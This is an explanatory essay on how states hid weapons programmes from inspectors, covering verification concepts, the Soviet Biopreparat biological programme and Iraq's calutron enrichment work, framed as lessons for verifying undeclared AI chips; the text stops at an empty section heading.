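# Hidden weapons stockpiles and facilities: how they were concealed, how they were found, and what they suggest about hidden AI chips

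## What counts as a concealed weapons programme?

A state has a concealed weapons programme if it develops, makes or keeps weapons that it has promised to give up or report, and hides this from the people whose job is to check. A secret stockpile does not count if the state made no such promise. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows Britain to keep nuclear weapons, and international inspectors can visit only the civilian sites that Britain chooses to offer. A British warhead store that nobody abroad knew about would therefore break no safeguards agreement. The same store in Iraq, which joined the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, would have been a violation.

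Most known cases involve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for which governments have written the widest bans. Hidden AI chips are a newer version of the problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs, and a joint body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. A state could cheat by holding chips that appear in no inventory.

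### The eleventh barrel

Checking normally starts with a declaration, a state's formal statement to an inspecting body of the weapons, materials and sites it holds. For example, *Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that state, to report the precise location, total quantity and detailed inventory of any chemical weapons it has. Inspectors then check the declaration's correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and its completeness (whether the state declared everything).

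Suppose a state declares ten barrels of nerve agent in one warehouse. Inspectors count and weigh the barrels, take a sample from each and seal the lids. Once a laboratory has tested the samples, they know whether the declaration was correct. If there were a hundred barrels and too little time to open them all, the inspectors could still calculate their chance of detecting a false declaration. For example, if the state had filled one barrel with water, opening fifty at random would give a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets targets for the probability of detection. Its safeguards glossary (2022) gives the example of a 50 per cent chance of detecting gross defects in fresh reactor fuel.

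If a state declares ten barrels, inspectors can check them by sampling from its list, but an undeclared eleventh barrel is on no list. It could be in any shed in the country or might not exist, and finding a thousand sheds empty would not settle which. Inspectors can still look for traces the barrel would leave, such as an invoice for more chemicals than ten barrels would need, or guards outside a supposedly empty building. They can also draw up a material balance, which compares everything a state acquired with what it can show it used, lost, destroyed or still holds. This is about as close as anyone gets to counting undeclared items, though bad bookkeeping can leave the same gap as a hidden barrel.

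So nobody can prove completeness the way they can prove a count. Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* quotes Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, as writing to its board in the 1990s that no safeguards system, however extensive, could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. Rockwood, who ran the non-proliferation section of the agency's legal office until 2013, thinks this is a poor reason to give up, since inspectors who search hard for signs of hidden work and find none can still reach a conclusion with high confidence. Some governments accepted that the agency could follow up such signs but denied that it could go looking for them. Blix replied by comparing this to looking for a lost key under the street lamp because the light is better there.

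### Research, production and stocks

"Programme" covers three things that a state can hide separately. Hidden research means laboratories, test ranges and the scientists who work in them. Hidden production means factories and their equipment, raw materials, power supply and waste. Hidden stocks are finished weapons, or the agent or bomb material for them, which may sit in a bunker long after the factory has closed.

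The law also treats weapons and facilities separately. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the terms of Iraq's disarmament after the Gulf War, lists chemical and biological weapons and stocks of agent separately from the facilities for research, development, support and manufacturing. According to the Indian treaty authority's summary, NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their weapons, their production facilities and any laboratories designed for developing chemical weapons. If a state had a duty to report a nuclear facility but did not, the IAEA counts it as undeclared even if the state has shut it down or is still building it.

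How long a secret lasted depends on whether the secret is a factory or what the factory made. A state might admit to a factory but hide some of its output, and inspectors who find a factory may not find everything it produced.

### What inspectors could see

#### Nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors track material because of the physics of the bomb. Uranium from the ground is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. A uranium bomb needs concentrated uranium-235, and raising its proportion is called enrichment. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, enrichment usually relies on the slight difference in their mass and must be repeated many times. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers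 generally want about 90 per cent.

The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Once a state has highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the agency cannot rule out that it could make a bomb. At 90 per cent enrichment, that is roughly 28 kilograms of metal, or about a litre and a half. A state that already had the metal, and had built and tested everything else, would need an estimated seven to ten days to turn it into bomb components. If it started with natural or low-enriched uranium, it would need an estimated three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore most want to watch enrichment and the production of plutonium, the other main bomb material, which comes from uranium irradiated in a reactor.

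Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The second paragraph of the standard agreement, which dates from 1971, applies safeguards "on all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state. VCDNP (2024), a research centre in Vienna, interprets this paragraph as aiming both to make sure that safeguards cover everything and to check that nobody diverts the material they cover.

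For twenty years inspectors mostly went to the sites that states had declared and checked the nuclear material accounts at each one. They also looked for undeclared production at those sites, especially at research reactors, but according to Rockwood they did not try to find out whether the state had nuclear material anywhere else. Until 1992 a state did not have to send the IAEA the preliminary design of a new plant until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, so it could legally keep a half-built enrichment plant secret.

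Lawyers still disagree about whether the IAEA could have done more. Rockwood argues that the limit came from habit, and points out that the drafters of the 1971 text rejected a proposal to confine inspection to the material that a state reported. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), on the blog Arms Control Law, calls this revisionism and argues that the broad reading dates from the aftermath of the Gulf War and owes much to American advocacy. The wording and the drafting history seem to favour Rockwood. But for a government deciding in 1985 whether it could get away with a secret plant, inspectors' actual practice mattered more than the powers they might have claimed, and there is little dispute about that practice. The IAEA's own account acknowledges that, until the early 1990s, its safeguards had only a "limited capability" to check whether a state had declared everything. The National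 Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) concludes that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 showed that the system could not ensure that a state under full safeguards had no undeclared activities. The reforms that followed gave inspectors more information and wider access.

#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Governments later tried to negotiate a protocol that would provide them. The effort failed, as Daley recounts, amid disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. As of August 2026, the convention still had no standing body to verify compliance. With no inspectorate to receive or check declarations, a member that breaks the ban risks exposure only by other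 states' intelligence services and its own defectors.

#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, looks much stronger. It has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and two main kinds of inspection. Routine inspections go to declared weapons sites and declared parts of the chemical industry. According to the American Chemical Society, by June 2014 the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 of them in over 80 countries and had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that members had declared. These visits are cooperative and are meant to verify what members have declared.

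The convention's tool for the eleventh is the challenge inspection, which any member may demand at any facility in another member's territory, declared or not. No member has ever demanded one, so challenge inspections have never found anything, though the power to demand them may still deter some violations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its first five years, and Iran denied it, but the United States never requested the inspection that might have settled the matter. Members have kept asking the inspectorate to stay ready for a challenge inspection, a request that OPCW (2022) traces to their 2013 review conference.

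#### Iraq after 1991

Resolution 687 went well beyond any of this, but only for Iraq. The Security Council adopted it on 3 April 1991 and made Iraq's acceptance a condition of the formal ceasefire. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything connected with a nuclear weapon. The biological part filled a gap, since Iraq had signed the 1972 convention but had not ratified it. The resolution also created a special commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites and supervise the destruction of what it found. The IAEA handled the nuclear side, with UNSCOM's help.

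Both bodies could immediately inspect Iraq's declared sites and, importantly, any undeclared sites that UNSCOM designated. In October 1991 the UN Security Council confirmed this power in Resolution 715 and extended it to overflights. The embargo on Iraq's exports, including oil, would stay in place until the Council had approved a programme for paying war compensation and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps.

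Even with these powers, inspectors were looking for undeclared items that might not exist. Rockwood notes that in 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council it could not prove a negative, even with the authority the Council's resolutions gave it.

### Dual use

Access to a site proves less than one might expect if the site has an innocent purpose. Dual-use technology has both a civilian and a weapons purpose, and almost all technology is dual use to some degree. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the label is too coarse to be much help, and splits it in two.

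Their first dimension, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its makers produce it differently for each use, how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability makes cheating easier, so other states want more inspection. High integration makes inspection more dangerous to accept, because inspectors will see much more than they came to check.

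Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 armament technologies along these lines and examined how efforts to limit them turned out. Some technologies moved between categories as they matured.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements, with little trouble over dual use | Warships and aircraft: agreements, with inspection restricted or absent |
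| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreement, with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970, cyber weapons: almost no agreements on limits |

Governments could monitor missiles in fixed silos largely by national technical means, their own remote monitoring by satellite and signals interception. An enrichment plant is harder to monitor this way because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In 1967 an American official said that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility but could seldom tell what went on inside. States accepted inspectors at nuclear sites partly because nuclear technology is somewhat separate from the rest of the economy, so a tour of a reactor reveals little about the army or the car industry. Chemistry has few military roles but a vast civilian industry, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection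 to protect their trade secrets.

Biology falls in the worst corner of the table. States did sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but Vaynman and Volpe count it in their theory's favour because it had major verification problems. That is slightly generous, although a ban without inspectors does fit their account of why inspection is so hard to agree on. Their theory is mainly about which agreements states can reach, not how often cheats get caught, but it also explains the appeal of civilian cover, meaning a real or pretended civilian activity that accounts for a weapons site's buildings, staff and purchases. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, in a building that may also hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

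## How did the Soviet Union hide a biological weapons programme inside a civilian agency?

Biopreparat was a Soviet state agency that made medicines and veterinary products. It also developed biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had promised in 1972 not to do. The agency gave the weapons programme a civilian explanation for its laboratories, factories and tens of thousands of staff.

### Founding and size

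Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928, but by the late 1960s it was stagnating. Generals cared more about nuclear weapons, and Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, credits the revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist who wanted money for modern biology and saw the military as the quickest way to get it. Ovchinnikov is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

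In 1971 the party and the government issued a secret decree that launched a new programme based on genetic engineering. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and became one of its three depositaries, the states that look after the treaty's official documents, alongside Britain and the United States. A further decree set up Biopreparat in 1973. Officials were therefore expanding the programme as they joined the ban, not just failing to shut down an old one in time.

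Security officers told the scientists that the United States was still making biological weapons, although President Nixon had renounced them in 1969. This was false, but the US government had encouraged the idea with a deception campaign in the late 1960s which implied that it had a secret programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

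Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian side of government, under the ministries responsible for medicine and the microbiological industry. But *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) describes how the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate funded it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. Smithson has visited 16 former Soviet weapons sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists. A council under the Academy of Sciences advised on the research, and five of the Academy's own institutes took part. The Agriculture Ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock. The Health Ministry's anti-plague institutes, which existed to protect the public from dangerous diseases, looked for pathogens that might make good weapons. The KGB guarded the complex and spied on its workers.

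Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999) gives slightly higher staff numbers for the programme than Smithson does, and a different number of participating military institutes.

| | Tucker | Smithson |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole programme** | about 70,000 staff | about 65,000 staff |
| **Biopreparat** | some 40,000 staff | roughly 30,000 staff in weapons work |
| **Defence Ministry** | roughly 15,000 staff at five institutes | roughly 15,000 staff; a dozen or so institutes |
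| **Agriculture Ministry** | about 10,000 staff | about 10,000 staff at six sites |
| **Number of sites** | 47, plus the five military ones | 40 to 50 in all |

The similar totals are weaker evidence than they seem because both rely on Ken Alibek, an army doctor who became Biopreparat's deputy director and defected in 1992. Tucker's total comes from Alibek, and Smithson cites both Alibek and Tucker. Their figures for Biopreparat may differ partly because Smithson counts only the employees who belonged to the weapons programme.

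Even the lowest of these figures is very large for a secret programme. Smithson estimates that Iraq's biological programme, which included the plant at Al Hakam, employed about 500 people. The Soviet programme was more than a hundred times larger, but most of its staff did not know what they were part of, which may help explain why it did not leak much sooner.

### How the concealment worked

Much of Biopreparat's civilian cover was real. Many of its sites made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad, so they had a genuine use for their fermenters, laboratories and trained microbiologists. The sites were also harder to pick out because the Soviet Union had a large civilian biotechnology industry.

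Officials also gave each secret activity a cover story, known as a "legend". According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), an outsider who learned that an institute was studying a dangerous virus would be told that it was developing a vaccine, while a curious local official would be told that the work was defensive and therefore secret. The second story was half true, because the Soviet Union did have a defensive programme, codenamed Problem 5. The treaty allows defensive research, so officials could use this story to explain the pathogens and the guards without admitting to anything illegal.

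The staff heard different stories depending on their security clearance. Smithson describes four levels:

- New recruits, often from the best universities, took what looked like ordinary research jobs, such as studying how a bacterium causes disease. Their managers told them not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories.
- At the second level, scientists learned that the work was military, but supposedly only for defence against an aggressive American programme.
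- At the third, they learned that it was offensive and heard about some of the weapons under development.
- At the fourth, they received details of particular weapons and some of the connections between them.

Scientists signed a secrecy undertaking at every level, and few ever knew the full scope of the work even at their own institute.

The legends probably fooled fewer people than this system suggests. Recruits noticed the unusual security at nearby buildings and guessed that their research had a military use, but they had few ways to tell outsiders. Censors reviewed everything before publication, only a handful of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad, and many who objected to the work believed that leaving would have extreme consequences. Because the work was compartmentalised, anyone who did talk could reveal only a small part of the programme.

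Senior officers lived under cover too. In his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek recalls being a colonel who never wore uniform and carried two versions of the Soviet internal passport. One identified him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat and the other showed his military rank.

The Soviet leadership also kept the programme secret from most of its own government. According to Zilinskas, it was more highly classified than even nuclear weapons, because international law was about to forbid it. He points to a two-volume American study of Soviet war planning in which the word "biological" never appears, though the study was based on interviews with former senior planners and analysts between 1990 and 1993.

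Biopreparat also held much of its production capacity in reserve, with plans to start large-scale production at standby plants if war came. Tucker lists such plants at Omutninsk, Pokrov, Berdsk, Penza, Kurgan and Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. A state that can restart production quickly needs to hide fewer finished weapons, and an idle production line in a pharmaceutical factory is easier to explain than a bunker full of bombs. The Soviet Union seems to have had stocks as well, though their size is disputed. At Stepnogorsk, satellite analysts could pick out the bunkers, but they could see little on the outside of the other buildings to suggest a huge weapons factory.

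The last step was to prepare sites for visitors, which the authorities had no need to do until 1990.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Before 1979, Western governments had little evidence of the programme. Overhead imagery from 1957 showed what looked like a military test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, where the Soviet Union did test biological weapons. But a 1965 American report declined to classify it as a biological weapons test site, partly because its test grids did not resemble those at American and Soviet proving grounds. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

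In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. This was a good cover story because it fitted some of the facts. Anthrax had occurred among livestock in the region since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that spring. The authorities also acted as if the story were true, putting up posters warning against uninspected meat and burning such meat at highway checkpoints. Meanwhile the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

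After reports reached the Western press early in 1980, American intelligence went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, analysts found roadblocks, as well as decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The US Defense Intelligence Agency also had accounts from four Soviet informants. One was a physician who had talked to colleagues treating the victims, whose symptoms did not fit infection through food or a cut in the skin. The evidence pointed to an accident at the compound but did not rule out contaminated meat as the cause.

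Some respected American scientists found the meat story believable. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 human cases, of which they said 79 were gastrointestinal and 17 were skin infections. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for years to visit the city, heard them speak. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) acknowledges that he and three of his co-authors found the Soviet account plausible but wanted more evidence. They were wrong about the meat, but they kept asking for access and were allowed to visit in June 1992.

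The team did not have the confiscated records, so they used a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. They also interviewed relatives and survivors, read gravestones and used local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They then worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. For 60 of them, that was within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

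The date came from five army reservists among the patients. They lived and worked outside the affected area but had attended classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever during the rest of the month. The first people fell ill two days later. Contaminated meat would be very unlikely to infect people in a line that matched the wind.

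The study established where the anthrax came from, but not what Compound 19's staff were doing with it. Officials there said they had been working on a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, whereas in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested ten kilograms. The case that the compound was a weapons plant rests on other evidence, including testimony from people who worked in the programme.

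Compound 19 was also a Defence Ministry site, so the outbreak did little to expose Biopreparat. It may even have given the agency a larger role in the weapons programme. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet Union closed the Sverdlovsk production plant soon after the accident and moved its work to Biopreparat's facility at Stepnogorsk.

### Pasechnik and the visits of 1991

During the 1980s, American agencies published increasingly confident claims about Soviet biological weapons. The main claim, that the programme existed and was using genetic engineering, turned out to be right. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, thought the estimates had little credibility because they so often went beyond the evidence. Many officials in London and Washington also assumed that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

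In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main research centres, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British officials flew him to England within hours and spent years debriefing him. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in the later visits to Soviet sites, argues in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that intelligence agencies had built up an impressive file by the mid-1980s, but that it took Pasechnik's information to get the attention of senior policymakers. President Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had said, and in 1990 Gorbachev invited a joint British and American team to visit some of Biopreparat's institutes.

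The two sides then had to negotiate which sites the team would visit, how long it would stay, what it could record and which vaccinations it would need. The Soviet authorities used the delay to clean up the sites. Smithson writes that the Politburo approved a plan to invite foreigners only to sites that had been cleaned up, where staff memorised cover stories and hid any incriminating evidence they could move.

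In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, all of which Pasechnik knew well:

- At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials refused access to the plague laboratories and to some of the chambers for testing airborne agents. They said that the areas were under quarantine, which Kelly calls spurious. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber for testing explosive release.
- At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were doing research on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them, but could not properly explain why the virus was there.
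- At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that special milling machines were for grinding salt.
- The fourth was the Institute of Immunology near Chekhov, and Kelly reports no particular confrontation there.

The visitors could not examine documents, and the two sides disagreed about taking samples. Even so, the clean-up only partly worked. Staff could remove papers and cultures, but could not easily remove a test chamber or a building designed to contain lethal organisms, and a rehearsed story about salt did not persuade specialists. Pasechnik's information helped a great deal, because the team knew before arriving what each institute was supposed to contain.

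### Admission and collapse

In December 1991 a Soviet team made a return visit to four American sites. They found remains of the programme that Nixon had closed, including old storage bunkers and disused weapons-filling lines. The team accused the United States of keeping a weapons capability in reserve, and the Soviet Union dissolved before they got home.

Alibek says that military leaders then asked him and other senior staff for reports that would help persuade Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, to keep the programme and go on hiding it. Yeltsin instead conceded in January 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and in April he ordered the programme to end. That autumn Alibek defected to the United States, where he gave officials their first comprehensive account of the programme, about two decades after the 1971 decree that began it.

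In September 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister said publicly that offensive work had continued until that March. If so, it was still going on when the foreign team toured the four institutes in January 1991. But Russia played down the programme in its formal declaration to the other treaty members that year, saying it had never achieved anything of military significance. Russian diplomats also went back to blaming meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, even though Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, had publicly blamed the military.

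Britain, the United States and Russia tried to settle the matter with a joint statement in September 1992, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with protection for commercial secrets. In an early test that November, a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's former institute with British and American observers present. Kelly recalls that the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission then concluded that nothing improper was going on.

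Teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. Each round covered only four sites, and Russian officials defined a site by its legal boundaries rather than its physical ones. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the teams also wanted to see, but the officials would allow access to a neighbouring building only if the teams gave up another site on their list. The teams still found signs of weapons work since 1975 at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, including large production areas in buildings hardened against attack and space for weapons-filling lines.

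The process broke down over the military institutes. Before allowing visits there, Russian negotiators wanted detailed agreement on rules and definitions, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Talks dragged on into the mid-1990s, and the visits never took place. Smithson blames Britain and the United States for applying too little political and economic pressure. Kelly is more sympathetic. He notes that the turmoil in Moscow limited how hard the two governments could push, but that without it there would have been no visits to any site.

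### The military sites

The Defence Ministry has never let foreign inspectors into its three main biological institutes, at Kirov, Sergiev Posad and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk). Outsiders therefore know far more about the part of the programme that was disguised as civilian than about the openly military part. The disguise itself may help explain this, because an agency that claimed to make medicines had few good reasons to turn visitors away, while the army could cite military secrecy.

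Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence what the three institutes have done since 1992. Zilinskas presumes that they still hold Soviet weapons strains and instructions for producing them. According to Smithson, a 2025 American assessment concluded that Russia was "extensively modernizing" the facilities it had inherited, including the one at Sergiev Posad. New buildings could serve either defensive research or weapons work, the same ambiguity that protected Biopreparat. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has officially maintained that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think that Russia may have kept parts of an offensive programme, but allow that "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared". They could not establish which countries the Soviet weapons were meant for.

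### How far to trust the defectors

Most of what is publicly known about the programme comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. The archives are closed, and Russian law forbids former staff to reveal secrets from before 1992. The main facts in these witnesses' accounts are well supported. Pasechnik and Alibek both described a large offensive programme behind a civilian front, foreign teams saw equipment that fitted their accounts, and the Russian government admitted to the programme.

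They are less reliable about what they did not see themselves. The compartmentalisation that hid the programme from foreigners also hid much of it from its own managers. Pasechnik, for example, never read the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov was said to have proposed the new programme, and knew of it only from friends at the Academy of Sciences. Biopreparat scientists learned about military plans mainly by talking to military colleagues. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Defence Ministry had yet spoken truthfully about its side of the work.

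Alibek held a higher post than the other defectors and made some of the most dramatic claims. In his memoir, he describes a 1988 meeting about arming SS-18 intercontinental missiles with biological agents, and says that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tonnes of anthrax. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed or tested an SS-18 system for delivering biological agents. The meeting could still have taken place, since officials can plan weapons that nobody ever builds, but this finding counts against treating the plan as a working capability.

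The stockpile figures are harder to judge. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make each year, but Americans who later visited plants such as Stepnogorsk were astonished by the capacity they found. Both could be right, because a plant can produce less than its capacity allows.

Disbelief caused mistakes too. When Alibek told his American debriefers that Soviet scientists had engineered pathogens to resist known medicines, an army scientist dismissed this as "sheer fantasy". Officials began to take him seriously only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined the sessions. Sergei Popov, another Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, says intelligence officials waited eight years to debrief him and then asked little about his past work.

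Some disagreements about the programme may last until the archives open. Smithson, drawing partly on Alibek, writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan in 1987 to develop new agents and build more production plants, while Zilinskas writes that he signed a secret decree that year to scale the programme back.

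## How did Iraq hide its uranium enrichment, and how was it found in 1991?

Unlike the Soviet Union, which broke a treaty that had no inspectors, Iraq had to hide its uranium enrichment from the IAEA. Its inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, twice a year to check the reactors and fuel. Scientists there began secret work on enriching uranium in 1982. Outsiders could not prove this until the summer of 1991, when Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers under Resolution 687.

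### How a calutron works

Iraq's main enrichment machine was a version of the calutron, which physicists at the University of California invented during the Second World War. Operators heat a uranium compound and turn the uranium atoms into ions, which carry an electric charge. A high voltage accelerates the ions into a vacuum chamber between the poles of a large magnet, whose field bends their path into a circle.

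The size of the circle depends on the ion's mass. An ion with charge q and mass m that passes through a voltage V gains energy qV = ½mv², where v is its speed. A magnetic field of strength B then holds it to a circle of radius r = mv/qB. Combining the two equations gives:

r = √(2mV/q) ÷ B

The charge, voltage and field are the same for every ion, so the radius varies only with the square root of the mass. Uranium-238 is about 1.3 per cent heavier than uranium-235, which makes its circle about 0.6 per cent larger.

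Iraq's large production separators had a radius of 1,200 millimetres, so the paths of the uranium-235 and uranium-238 ions differed in radius by about 7.6 millimetres. After half a turn, each ion is a full diameter from where it started, which doubles the gap to about 15 millimetres. Graphite pockets that far apart can catch the two isotopes separately. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) gives a shortcut for calculating the gap, which is the radius times the difference in mass, divided by the average mass, or 1,200 × 3 ÷ 238 here.

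In practice the beams blur because ions leave the source at slightly different angles and collide with stray gas, so some uranium-238 ends up in the wrong pocket. Iraq therefore planned two stages. Large separators would enrich natural uranium to about 18 per cent, and smaller ones would raise that to 93 per cent. Erkman and colleagues believe Iraq also used a magnetic field that weakened towards the edge. Such a field would roughly double the gap between the beams but blur them more, so separation would improve by about half.

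Calutrons are also slow. Albright (1997) calculates in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that a large separator working as designed would have collected about two kilograms of uranium a month, of which only 14 grams would have been uranium-235. The 70 large and 20 small separators Iraq planned to install at its first plant would together have made about 13 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year.

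### An obsolete method

The United States used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them for gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers and can process far more material. By the mid-1950s, it had declassified nearly everything about calutrons. Erkman and colleagues explain that the principles were already familiar from ordinary laboratory instruments, and that officials did not expect any country to make bomb material with calutrons.

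Specialists still did not expect it in 1991. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), Jay Davis and David Kay call this a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Davis was an accelerator specialist on two of the inspection teams, and Kay led three. They recall that some experts found the idea hard to believe even after inspectors had begun to uncover the programme.

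The method was obsolete for companies selling reactor fuel, which have to compete on price, but Iraq did not have to. According to Albright, when Iraqi scientists compared the options in 1981, they liked that the designs were in the open literature. The main parts were large and stationary, which suited inexperienced engineers better than a centrifuge's fast-spinning rotor, and a breakdown in one separator would not stop the others. Governments had also left the main equipment off their nuclear export control lists. Davis and Kay add that Iraq had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused.

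Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspections, objects in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* to calling the method "obsolete". He argues that computers and advances in particle accelerators could have transformed it since the 1940s. Iraq did use computer controls to save labour, but it still struggled to make the machines work. The sceptics were largely right that the method was difficult, but they wrongly assumed this would deter a determined government.

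At least one physicist had suspected Iraq of wanting calutrons. In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and asked detailed questions about how its staff had built an unusual large magnet. The engineer claimed to be interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, which this was not. André Gsponer, who worked on the experiment that used the magnet, heard about the visit from a colleague and concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium. In 1980 he warned about the technique and mentioned Iraq in a document for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but he could not get anyone interested.

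Gsponer and his co-authors suspect that Western governments knew about the programme and let it continue, but this seems unlikely because American planners did not know what Iraq's main calutron plant was when their aircraft first hit it in 1991. The visit is better evidence of when Iraq became interested. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the head of the programme, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in June 1981. That may be true of the decision to fund it, but someone in Baghdad was apparently studying the magnets two years earlier.

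### How Iraq hid the programme

Jafar had trained in Britain and worked at CERN. He ran the programme from an office inside Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission until late 1988, when the government moved it to the ministry for industry and military production. In January 1989 the office became Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* (2004), part of a report by the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Estimates of its size vary. Davis and Kay give 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers for the whole nuclear programme, while the Iraq Survey Group refers only to "several thousand personnel" in early 1991, though they may not have counted the same people.

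#### Tuwaitha

IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage area. Thorne estimates that these areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors had no routine reason to enter the other buildings, including Building 80, where Iraq began enriching uranium in the spring of 1988.

Iraq also cheated inside the area that the IAEA inspected. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* describes how scientists secretly irradiated uranium in the Soviet-built reactor, stopping and starting so that inspectors would not notice. They extracted only a few grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb.

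#### Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

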